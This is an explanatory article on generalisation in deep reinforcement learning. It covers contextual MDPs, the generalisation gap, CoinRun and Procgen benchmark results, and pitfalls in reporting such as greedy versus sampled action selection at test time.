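# Generalisation in deep reinforcement learning

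## What does it mean for a trained policy to generalise?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the program stores what it learns in a neural network. Researchers have trained such networks to play video games from pixels, to play Go and to control robots, and they have commonly scored each network in the same environment it trained in. Generalisation concerns how well the network scores in other environments, such as a game level it has never played or a robot slightly heavier than the simulated one it trained on. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from the single-environment case.

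### Agents, rewards and policies

The learner is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new observation. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot arm that picks up and places objects. The actions might be voltages applied to the motors, the observations the latest joint angles and velocities, and the reward +1 for each object placed, less a small penalty for jerky movement. The chapter counts motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. Wear in a motor therefore changes the environment, even though the motor is inside the robot.

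A policy, written π, is the rule that maps what the agent observes to the action it takes. One run from a starting point to an end, such as a single play of a game, is an episode. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. The aim of training is a policy with the highest expected return, where the expectation averages over randomness in both the environment and the policy.

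The usual formal model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introduction to the field's key concepts, distinguishes the state, which describes the world completely, from the observation, which may omit information. For instance, a single frame of a video game does not show which way a ball is travelling.

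Most algorithms also estimate value functions. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if it first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage of action a, Q(s, a) − V(s), is how much better the action is than what the policy would do on average.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), one of two algorithms that recur throughout the literature on generalisation. Its network takes the last four frames of a game and estimates the value, Q, of each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes takes a random one to keep exploring. It stores every step in a memory, from which training draws random samples. For each sampled step, training moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′),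 the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. In the version described by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, the agent acts under its current policy for a fixed number of steps, and a learned value function helps to turn the rewards into an advantage estimate for each action taken. Several passes of training over this batch make actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so, before the agent collects a new batch. The algorithm tracks the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one. Once that ratio has moved about 20% in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the training objective. Schulman and colleagues tested this limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy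 scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 with neither the limit nor any other penalty.

Those averages come from the last 100 episodes of training, so they measure performance on the tasks the policies were learning. Mnih and colleagues likewise evaluated each network on the Atari game it had trained on. Neither algorithm has a term for how the policy would perform in any other environment. If a policy trained this way generalises, that is a by-product of the data, the network and the course of training.

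### Families of environments

Describing unseen environments requires a model of many environments at once. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) provides one. Its motivating example is a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device. These attributes affect how a visitor behaves, stay fixed during a visit, and may be unknown to the site's operator. Hallak and colleagues called such a fixed influence the context. Their contextual MDP consists of a set of contexts, a state space and an action space that all contexts share, and a function that assigns an MDP to each context c.

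The fullest treatment of the subject is *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021), which adapts this model by separating training contexts from test contexts. Its main example is Procgen, a suite of video games in which an algorithm builds each level from a random seed (procedural generation). Each game is a contextual MDP, and the seed is the context. In the standard protocol, a policy trains on 200 fixed seeds for 25 million steps and is then scored on the full distribution of levels.

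Write J(π, c) for the expected return of policy π in context c. Averaging over the two distributions of contexts gives two numbers, and the generalisation gap is their difference:

J_train(π) = average of J(π, c) over training contexts

J_test(π) = average of J(π, c) over test contexts

gap(π) = J_train(π) − J_test(π)

A context stays the same for a whole episode, unlike noise. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues, 2019) makes this distinction for robots. Sensor errors and gusts of wind vary from step to step, while the robot's mass or type of camera stays fixed until someone changes it. A policy can learn to tolerate noise and still fail when the context changes.

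The context may be visible to the policy or hidden from it. A self-driving car is given its destination, but has to infer how slippery the road is. When the context is hidden, the policy can use only the evidence in its observations.

### How test contexts can differ from training contexts

The easiest test, which Procgen uses, draws new contexts from the same distribution as the training contexts. Procgen's seeds have no meaningful order, so a new seed is neither between the training seeds nor beyond them. Kirk and colleagues consider this a drawback of benchmarks built on seeds alone, because the experimenter can vary little besides the number of training levels.

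When contexts are numbers, such as masses and friction coefficients, interpolation means testing inside the range covered in training, and extrapolation means testing outside it. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built both tests into six simulated control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Each task has a Deterministic version with default parameters, a Random version that draws every parameter from an interval around its default, and an Extreme version that draws from two further intervals, one on each side. A policy trained on Random has to interpolate when tested on Random and extrapolate when tested on Extreme. The experiments confirmed that extrapolation is harder.

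In the Random-to-Random test, interpolation is the same as testing on new samples from the training distribution, but the two can differ in other tests. For example, if training covers robot masses of 1 to 2 kg and of 3 to 4 kg, a test at 2.5 kg is interpolation even though the training distribution would never produce that robot.

When environments vary in several parameters, a test can fall between interpolation and extrapolation, a case Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. In their example, some training environments have friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, and the rest have gravity between 0.5 and 1 with friction fixed at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that each appeared in training, but never together. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 requires extrapolation in both parameters.

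Which part of the environment has changed can matter as much as where the test conditions lie relative to the training range. The observations may change while the underlying task stays the same, as when someone swaps the camera. The dynamics may change, so that the same action has a different effect. The reward may change because the goal has moved, and then the policy usually needs some indication of the new goal, or no single policy could serve all contexts. The starting states can also differ, as they do between game levels with different layouts. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the common label "out-of-distribution" indicates that training and test conditions differ but does not identify the mechanism.

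| Test | Position relative to training | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| New level of a procedurally generated game | New sample from the same distribution | Starting state, observations |
| Robot mass inside the trained range | Interpolation | Dynamics |
| Robot mass beyond the trained range | Extrapolation | Dynamics |
| Familiar friction and familiar gravity, never seen together | Combinatorial interpolation | Dynamics |
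| A camera of a type absent from training | Outside the training set | Observations |
| New goal position, same physics | Depends on the goals used in training | Reward |
| Physical robot after training in simulation | Outside the simulated set | Dynamics, observations, starting state |

Transfer from simulation to real hardware is the least clear-cut case. Kirk and colleagues fit it into the framework by treating simulated and physical environments as two parts of one set of contexts, with training confined to the simulated part. The reward normally stays the same, while nearly everything else changes slightly. Training on a wide enough spread of simulated parameters may bring the real robot close to the training range, but Zhao and colleagues argue that a simulation can never model an unconstrained real environment exactly.

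Research covers some of these kinds of change more than others. Of the 55 environments in the survey by Kirk and colleagues, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. This is largely because rearranging objects or recolouring a scene takes less engineering than building a simulator with adjustable physics. Evidence that a method "improves generalisation" therefore often comes from tests with new layouts and colours, and the improvement may not carry over to changes in dynamics, such as a heavier robot.

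### Zero-shot generalisation, adaptation and fine-tuning

A test also has to specify whether the policy may keep learning after it enters a new environment. In zero-shot generalisation it may not, and its performance counts from the first episode. Kirk and colleagues justify this restriction on practical grounds. Current algorithms often need too much experience, or behave too unsafely while learning, to train from scratch in the real world, and even a policy that will go on learning after deployment must perform acceptably at first. Avoiding further training also helps where people have to audit or verify a policy, because they would have to do so again after each update.

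A policy can adapt within an episode and still count as zero-shot. If it has memory, for example through a recurrent network, it can use all its observations and actions since the episode began. It might push an object, register how far the object slides, and push less hard the next time, without any change to the network's weights. Kirk and colleagues count this as zero-shot because the early mistakes lower the score like any others.

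Even a policy without memory can sometimes use such evidence. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) describes a grid world in which a hidden wind pushes the agent towards one wall, so that after a while the agent's position alone reveals the wind. The paper measures how much knowing the wind improves prediction of the next state. The improvement was 0.871 on the paper's scale when averaged equally over all interior positions and winds, but 0.077 at the positions the agent visited, after accounting for which winds tend to lead there. The study used random actions and trained no policies, so it measured prediction and not return. Still, the results suggest that when a memoryless policy copes with randomised physics, the task may have required less inference than its designer supposed.

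Fine-tuning changes the network's weights. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) describes a well-known method in which the agent plays a few episodes in the new task, then updates its network by gradient steps on that experience. Training prepares the network so that a few such steps improve its performance substantially. The method belongs to meta-reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn to learn. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the most prevalent setting as one in which an agent has a handful of episodes to master a new task, such as finding a goal hidden somewhere on a circle around its starting point. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some evaluations add up the return over the first k episodes, so low returns during exploration reduce the score, while others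 leave the first k episodes unscored and score the next one.

The choice of convention can change which of two policies ranks higher. For example, one policy might score 60 in its first episode on a new track and 90 after ten episodes of fine-tuning, while another scores 75 from the start and stays there. The second generalises better zero-shot, but the first is the better choice if poor performance during those ten episodes is acceptable.

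### What the gap does and does not measure

Suppose two policies play the same racing game, with returns scaled so that 100 is the best possible. Policy A averages 95 on the training tracks and 60 on the test tracks. Policy B averages 80 and 75.

| Policy | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 35 |
| B | 80 | 75 | 5 |

Selecting on training return means picking A and losing 15 points on unseen tracks. Zhao and colleagues found the same problem in their continuous-control experiments, where choosing algorithms by training return led to the wrong choice for generalisation. In this example the policy with the smaller gap is the right one to pick, but a small gap should not be the goal in itself.

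A third policy, C, drives slowly into the first barrier on every track and scores 30 on both the old tracks and the new ones. Its gap is zero, the smallest of the three, even though its scores are the lowest on both sets. Kirk and colleagues give the limiting case of a policy that acts at random, which is likely to have a gap of zero because it has learned nothing that could fail to transfer. The gap can also mislead when the test contexts are easier than the training ones, because even a badly overfitted policy can then have a small or negative gap.

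Test return equals training return minus the gap, so an intervention can raise test return by improving training return, shrinking the gap, or both. But an intervention can also shrink the gap by lowering training return without changing test return. For example, a regulariser that lowered policy A's training return from 95 to 65 and left its test return at 60 would cut the gap from 35 to 5 with no improvement in average performance on unseen tracks.

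Kirk and colleagues keep the gap as a secondary measure. If policy A had scored 78 on the test tracks, it would have beaten B's 75, but its gap would have been 17, compared with 5 for B. Someone planning to use one of the two methods in a quite different setting might still prefer B's, because its training score seems a better guide to how it will perform there. This makes sense only if B performs well enough to be worth using. For most purposes, test return is the main measure and the gap supplements it.

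An average return also doesn't show how performance varies between environments. A test return of 75 may mean 75 on every track, or 100 on three quarters of them and 0 on the rest. This difference hardly matters in a game but is important for a vehicle. Some methods therefore train on the worst-scoring environments in each batch, though Packer and colleagues observe that a policy trained to avoid a few failures may earn a lower return in many ordinary cases.

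### Why generalisation needs assumptions

No training method can produce a policy that does well in arbitrary unseen environments. For example, an agent stands in a corridor with two doors, and in every training context a reward of 1 lies behind the left door. Two possible test contexts look exactly like the training corridors, but the reward is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. A policy that goes left with probability p has an expected return of p in the first and 1 − p in the second, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. The training experience is the same whichever test follows, so choosing the left door relies on the assumption that new corridors resemble the training ones.

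The definition of a contextual MDP does not require its contexts to have anything in common, so one can always construct a family of environments in which training is uninformative about the test. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest, without offering a formal proof, that some analogue of the "no free lunch" theorem applies. That theorem states that no optimisation method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. If an analogue does apply, a change that improves generalisation in one family of environments may well harm it in another, so a claim of better generalisation is incomplete unless it names the family.

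A policy that generalises can be hard to find even when the environments are very similar. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) considered families of environments with nearly the same transition probabilities and rewards. They also assumed that a single policy is close to optimal from the starting state of every environment, so a policy that generalises is guaranteed to exist. They proved that in the worst case no algorithm can find it efficiently, meaning with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of actions, the length of the episode and the dimension of the state description. This holds even if the algorithm may query any state and each environment is easy to solve by itself.

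Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that does generalise efficiently under a stronger condition, where one policy is close to optimal from *every* state in every environment and the environments share deterministic transitions. The weaker condition does not constrain the policy in states that the good policy never visits, and an agent that has yet to find that policy may spend much of its time in them. This is a worst-case theorem, and practical benchmarks may be easier, but it does undercut the intuition that a policy should transfer simply because two environments look alike.

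Extra information can replace shared structure. In the corridor, a sign showing the reward's location would remove the difficulty, as would a second attempt with memory of the first. *World Action Planner* (2026) summarises theoretical results showing that a policy that does not know the context cannot be optimal in each new environment unless it can interact further or use its history. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for giving agents an explicit description of the context wherever one is available.

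In practice, researchers make these assumptions when they design an experiment. Procgen assumes that test levels come from the same generator as training levels. Domain randomisation, which draws the simulator's parameters at random during training, relies on the real environment falling within or near the randomised range. Other methods assume that a small set of underlying states lies behind the images, so a policy can safely ignore anything else that changes on the screen. Kirk and colleagues complain that designers often leave such assumptions unstated, which makes it difficult to work out afterwards why a policy generalised or failed to.

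## How large is the drop from training environments to unseen ones?

The drop can be large even in the mildest test of generalisation, where new levels come from the same generator as the training levels. In a 2018 experiment with a simple platform game, policies that completed over 99% of their 100 training levels completed only about 67% of new ones. Most of the drop disappeared with thousands of training levels. Later work on harder games also found that the drop shrinks as the number of training levels grows. In a few of those games, though, scores on new levels are so low that they are hard to interpret without comparing them with random play.

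### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the platform game CoinRun as a test of generalisation. A character starts at the far left of each level and must reach a coin at the far right, past obstacles that are fatal to touch. The coin is the only reward and always has the same value, so the average return is proportional to the share of levels completed. An episode ends when the character reaches the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

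Each level comes from a random seed. The generator first picks one of three difficulty settings, which affects how many sections the level has, how large they are and how often obstacles appear. The policy observes a small colour image centred on the character. A single image does not show motion, so Cobbe and colleagues painted the character's velocity into one corner as two small squares. They also kept the game simple enough that PPO, given enough levels and time, learns a near-optimal policy for all of them. A low score on new levels therefore can't be simply because the game is too hard for the algorithm.

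The experiment used nine training sets. Eight contained between 100 and 16,000 levels, and the ninth was unlimited, with a new seed for every episode. PPO trained for 256 million steps on each set. Each finished policy's score is its average over 10,000 episodes, on either training levels or unseen levels, without further learning. The whole procedure ran five times, with newly generated sets each time. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of the same work, reports an average episode length of about 100 steps, so each run comprised roughly 2.5 million episodes, or about 25,000 per level in the smallest set and 160 per level in the set of 16,000.

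This procedure was applied to two image-processing networks: Nature-CNN, a three-layer design known from work on Atari games, and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The table shows the percentage of levels each completed.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, test | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
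| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The IMPALA-CNN policies trained on 100 levels failed on 0.6% of those levels and 33% of unseen ones. With 4,000 training levels, the failure rate rose from 2.3% on training levels to 4.1% on unseen ones, a gap of less than two percentage points. This gap hardly matters in a game, but for a machine that can break something when it fails, the ratio of failure rates may be more informative than the difference in scores.

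The choice of network did not affect the test score with 100 training levels, but changed it by over 17 points with 4,000. A better network apparently needs a varied training set before its advantage carries over to new levels. Anyone comparing the networks on a very small training set would have concluded that they generalise equally well.

Both gaps had nearly closed by 16,000 levels. IMPALA-CNN's test score rose by 31 points while its training score hardly changed. Nature-CNN's gap shrank by the same amount, but about a third of that came from its training score falling from 99.5% to 89.2%, presumably because the smaller network could no longer fit every level. With an unlimited supply of levels, Nature-CNN also failed on about 10% of them. Memorising particular levels can't explain these failures, because the policy almost never played the same level twice.

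Cobbe and colleagues used the 500-level set, where the gaps are 27 and 19 points, as their standard test for regularisation methods, including L2 regularisation and dropout.

### Mazes and larger levels

CoinRun turned out to be a fairly easy test of generalisation. The same group ran the experiment on two games that require memory, adding a recurrent layer to IMPALA-CNN to carry information from one step to the next. In RandomMazes, the agent looks for a goal in a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide and sees only the 9 × 9 patch around itself. In CoinRun-Platforms, the agent collects several coins spread across a larger level with moving monsters. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns another 9.

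| Game and unit | Training levels | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandomMazes, % completed | 1,000 | 92.1 | 68.1 |
| | 4,000 | 92.9 | 77.8 |
| | 16,000 | 99.2 | 87.5 |
| | 64,000 | 98.6 | 97.7 |
| | Unlimited | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| CoinRun-Platforms, points | 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| | 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| | 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| | 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| | Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

Training on 16,000 levels nearly closed the gap in CoinRun but left a gap of almost 12 points in RandomMazes, where it took about 64,000 mazes to bring the gap below one point. The mazes look far simpler than CoinRun's levels, so visual complexity does not reliably predict how many levels a policy needs. With few training levels, the drop was even steeper in CoinRun-Platforms, where policies trained on 100 levels lost five-sixths of their score on new ones.

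Training scores also rose overall as the number of levels grew, which is surprising. In supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, performance on the training data usually falls as the training set grows, because there is more to fit. In RandomMazes the training score rose from 92% with 1,000 mazes to 99% with 16,000. In CoinRun-Platforms it first fell from 14.0 to 10.4, then rose above 14.0. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels forms an accidental curriculum. Levels vary in difficulty, and skills the policy learns on easy ones help it with hard ones if they are general enough. If so, generalisation matters even to someone interested only in the training score.

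The CoinRun-Platforms scores also depend on training length. The policies were trained for 2 billion steps, but with unlimited levels the score was still rising at that point. It levelled off at about 20 points after about 6 billion steps. Policies trained on larger sets of levels may therefore score higher partly because they learn faster.

### Procgen

Results from one or two games may be peculiar to those games, so Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, built Procgen, the suite of 16 games that most later work uses. It includes shooters, platform games, mazes and a version of CoinRun that is considerably harder because it lacks the painted velocity. All 16 games use the same image format and the same set of 15 actions.

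The games have two difficulty modes. The recommended protocol for hard mode is 500 training levels and 200 million steps, which took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. The protocol for easy mode is the 200 levels and 25 million steps described earlier, which took about three hours. The easy-mode protocol has become the more common choice. Both protocols test on the full distribution of levels.

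In hard mode, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Policies overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, training scores again rose with the number of levels once the set passed a certain size. A further experiment gives some support to the curriculum explanation, in which easier levels make a policy more likely to reach a reward by chance and so have something to learn from. In eight of the games, the researchers trained PPO on a single difficult level. Its average return was 0 after 200 million steps, although PPO makes good progress in the same games when levels vary.

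Another experiment imitated the way Atari games present their content. The policy played levels in a fixed sequence rather than a random level each episode, moving on when it completed a level and returning to the start when it failed. It became competent at the first several levels in most games and rarely got beyond the twentieth. The training curve showed steady progress, but scores collapsed when the researchers put the levels in random order for the test. They concluded that the policies had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

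Since raw returns differ between games, the benchmark rescales each return R before averaging:

normalised return = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

R_max is roughly the best achievable return. R_min, which corresponds to a score of 0, is the return of a policy trained with the screen blanked out. In the easy mode of heist, for example, R_min is 3.5 and R_max is 10, so a return of 6.75 gives a score of 0.5.

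### Where scores stand in 2025 and 2026

The gap remains after several years of work on the benchmark. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that algorithms such as PPO show significant differences between training and test performance in all 16 games.

A result from August 2026 gives an idea of current scores under the easy protocol. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a descendant of DQN that averages the value estimates of 16 networks, and compared its returns on unseen levels with those of the Procgen paper's PPO. The table shows some of these returns beside the benchmark's constants.

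| Game | PPO, test | New method, test | Playing blind (R_min) | R_max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 25.0 | 54.9 | 2.5 | 64 |
| BigFish | 3.0 | 18.1 | 1 | 40 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 16.0 | 1.5 | 19 |
| CoinRun | 8.8 | 6.0 | 5 | 10 |
| Chaser | 5.5 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 13 |
| Maze | 5.7 | 2.0 | 5 | 10 |
| Heist | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 10 |

The improvements in the first three games are very large. But in maze and heist, the new method did worse than a policy that cannot see the screen, and PPO also did worse than that policy in heist. Chen and colleagues attribute the weak results in chaser, heist and maze to rare rewards and long chains of necessary actions, which their method does not address.

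The paper reports an average normalised score of 0.40 for its new method, against 0.33 for PPO. Normalising the paper's own returns for all 16 games with the benchmark's published constants gives about 0.34 and 0.33. Counting negative scores as zero would bring the new method's average back to 0.40. Most of the apparent improvement in the average therefore depends on how one treats two games in which the new method's policy did worse than a policy that cannot see the game. The per-game returns are a better summary, because they show large gains in some games and losses in others.

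Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, call maze and heist the most challenging Procgen games for generalisation. In maze, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. In heist, the player has to collect keys from around a maze to open the matching coloured locks between them and a gem. According to the paper, algorithms had done only slightly better than a random walk on these games before a 2023 method based on exploration.

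Their own experiment suggests that 200 levels aren't necessarily too few. People demonstrated how to play 200 levels of each game, and a network learned to imitate them. Some players saw the whole level, while others saw only their immediate surroundings and had to explore, taking about 52 steps per maze instead of 29. The network received the full image in both cases. Both kinds of imitator approached the maximum score on the training levels. On new levels, the imitator of the exploring players kept improving during training, while the other's score fell slightly. In maze, the researchers also gave the imitator of the players who saw the whole level over twice as many demonstrations, to match the total number of steps, and it still overfitted. The scores aren't directly comparable with PPO's because this was imitation learning, not reinforcement learning. But the experiment shows that the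 same number of levels can lead to quite different test scores, depending on the behaviour a policy learns.

Procgen results are hard to compare across papers because training setups and measures differ. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses hard mode with 500 levels, but only eight of the games and 50 million steps, a quarter of the usual training. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* divides each score by PPO's score in the same game, so 1 means "as good as PPO", not "close to the maximum". *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases its table on a single evaluation at the end of training, in 100 parallel copies of the game. The main learning curves in *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026) show returns on the 200 training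 levels, which are a legitimate measure of learning but could easily be mistaken for test scores because Procgen is associated with generalisation.

### What a reported gap measures

Even within a single paper, the meaning of a generalisation gap depends on how the experimenter obtained the two scores it compares. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) examines how the policy picks its actions during the test and what score random play would earn on the same levels, two details that papers often leave unstated.

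A PPO policy outputs a probability for each of the 15 actions, and during training the agent samples its action from these probabilities. At test time, the agent can keep sampling or switch to greedy selection, which always takes the most probable action. The two rules give almost the same behaviour if one action has nearly all the probability, but otherwise they produce different policies from the same weights.

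Keshari trained PPO on 200 easy levels in each of eight games, for 8 million steps. Each game had six runs, three with each of two networks. Every final policy then played under both rules, on the training levels and on 100 held-out levels. A random policy, choosing uniformly among the 15 actions, played the same sets of levels.

| Game | Random, held-out | Sampled, held-out | Greedy, held-out | Gap, sampled | Gap, greedy |
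|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |

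In miner, a digging game with falling boulders, the trained networks scored 5.93 on held-out levels when they sampled actions, about five times the random score of 1.17. The same networks scored 0.60 when they acted greedily, below random play in all six runs. Whether they appeared to generalise therefore depended on the rule for choosing actions. In fruitbot, the greedy rule gave the higher score in all six runs, so no fixed correction can convert results under one rule into results under the other.

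Greedy selection probably scores below chance because it makes the policy repeat itself. If a policy in a maze slightly prefers "left" at one junction and "right" at the next, the greedy version walks back and forth between them until time runs out, whereas the sampled version eventually leaves. Keshari also considered a second explanation, that the policy splits its probability between duplicate actions. In miner, three of the 15 actions move the player left. If each has probability 0.2 and "up" has 0.25, greedy selection goes up, even though the total probability of moving left is 0.6. To test this explanation, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the largest total. Scores in miner and heist stayed below random play, which is evidence against the second explanation but does not prove the first.

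The duplicate actions also make entropy, a popular shortcut for judging whether training has worked, less reliable. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probabilities across actions, and a high value can suggest that the policy has learned little. Policies in Miner had 77% of the maximum possible entropy but performed far better than chance. Two-thirds of that entropy came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects.

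In heist, the problem is the opposite: a score can look plausible but be little evidence of skill. Each episode returns either 0 or 10, so the average return gives the share of levels completed. On held-out levels, the policy reached the gem about 29% of the time with sampled actions and 5% with greedy ones, compared with 32% for random play. Keshari could not distinguish the sampled policy from random play, but the test was too imprecise to show that they were equal. The drop in return from training to held-out levels was 0.71 for the greedy policy, less than half the 1.54 for the sampled policy, but the greedy policy did worse than random play on both sets of levels.

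In heist, random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the held-out ones, a difference within sampling error. Still, two finite sets of levels can differ in difficulty. Random play involves no learning, so running it on both sets is an easy way to check.

### How the gap changes with longer training

Eight million steps is about a third of the usual number, so these policies were far from fully trained. Keshari extended training on three of the games to 25 million steps.

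| Game | Training return, 8M → 25M steps | Held-out return, 8M → 25M steps | Gap, 8M → 25M steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 18.12 → 29.98 | 18.35 → 27.87 | −0.23 → 2.11 |
| FruitBot | 24.10 → 26.88 | 22.89 → 20.96 | 1.22 → 5.92 |
| Heist | 4.42 → 6.94 | 2.88 → 3.00 | 1.54 → 3.94 |

The gap widened in all three games. In starpilot the policies still became much better at new levels, so the gap alone is misleading. In fruitbot the held-out return fell while the training return rose, as expected from overfitting. In heist the policies learned the training levels fairly well but remained at chance on new ones. The longer runs also used 256 parallel copies of the game instead of 16, which changes how often the network updates, so the differences are not purely an effect of longer training.

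The study is also limited to half of Procgen's games and a single algorithm. Its training code omitted the usual rescaling of rewards, and its coinrun and bossfight scores were clearly lower than those in the original Procgen paper after the same number of steps. Six runs per game were too few to establish whether the policies in bigfish and bossfight beat random play, partly because the two networks differed so much. In bigfish, one averaged 1.22 on held-out levels and the other 4.42. The discrepancy between greedy and sampled action selection may well be smaller in better-trained policies, whose probabilities tend to be more concentrated. In heist, though, it persisted at 25 million steps, where the greedy policy scored 0.92 on held-out levels and the sampled one 3.00.

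Random play is also an easy baseline to beat. In dodgeball, the sampled policy scored 1.09, clearly above the random score of 0.47 but below the 1.5 that the Procgen paper reports for a policy trained without seeing the screen. Such a blind policy can still learn that some actions are better than others on average, so beating it is stronger evidence that a policy uses what it sees. The two baselines are easy to confuse. For instance, *Impoola* (2025) describes the benchmark's lower constant as the score of a random agent, but in coinrun that constant is 5, while Keshari's random policy scored 3.28.

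### What a sound report states

Studies of generalisation should report the return on new levels first, alongside the training return and the gap between the two. They should also give the number of training levels, the difficulty mode and the number of training steps, since each can change the result by more than a new algorithm does. In CoinRun, increasing the number of training levels from 500 to 4,000 raised IMPALA-CNN's test score by over 15 points with no change to the algorithm.

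Reported results should also state whether the agent's actions were sampled or chosen greedily during testing, because a reader may assume one rule when the code applies the other. The choice is often accidental. Keshari inspected the published code of 12 Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven of them tested on held-out levels, and all 11 sampled the actions of their PPO-style policies. In nine, the code that ran the test didn't specify sampling but took it from a default or from the training loop. Sampling is a reasonable choice because it evaluates the policy that training produced. For a method like DQN, which has no action probabilities to sample from, greedy selection does the same.

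The score should also come from a single version of the policy. Six of the 11 projects reported a running average of recent test episodes, collected during training. The policy changes between those episodes, so the average combines several versions and may not match the score of any one of them. These projects measured training returns the same way, so comparing training and test returns is still fair. Saving the network at a fixed point and testing that version removes the ambiguity.

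Results vary with both the training seed and the choice of test levels, and repeating one does not make up for neglecting the other. Training the same algorithm from two different seeds gives two different policies, so only repeated training runs show whether an improvement is reliable. The CoinRun level-count experiment had five runs per set, and the Procgen experiments had three or four. When Keshari compared two networks on heist with three random selections of levels, the p-value for the difference in held-out return (the probability of a difference at least that large if the networks were equally good) ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. A researcher who used only one selection could have reported either a significant difference or no significant difference. Testing the same saved policies on more levels reduces the noise from level selection, but it does not increase the number of independent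 training runs.

A comparison of generalisation gaps can be statistically significant but not worthwhile if both policies have hardly generalised. On heist at 25 million steps, one of the two networks had a reliably smaller gap than the other, by about 1 point, but neither clearly beat random play on new levels.

Outside Procgen there is less agreement about the basic score. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026), a study of drone racing, states that the field has no consensus on how to measure generalisation. Return is awkward for racing because its scale differs from track to track, and a plain success rate ignores speed. The paper instead scores each unseen track as success multiplied by a measure of how well the drone flew it, then averages over tracks:

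score = average over test tracks of (success × performance)

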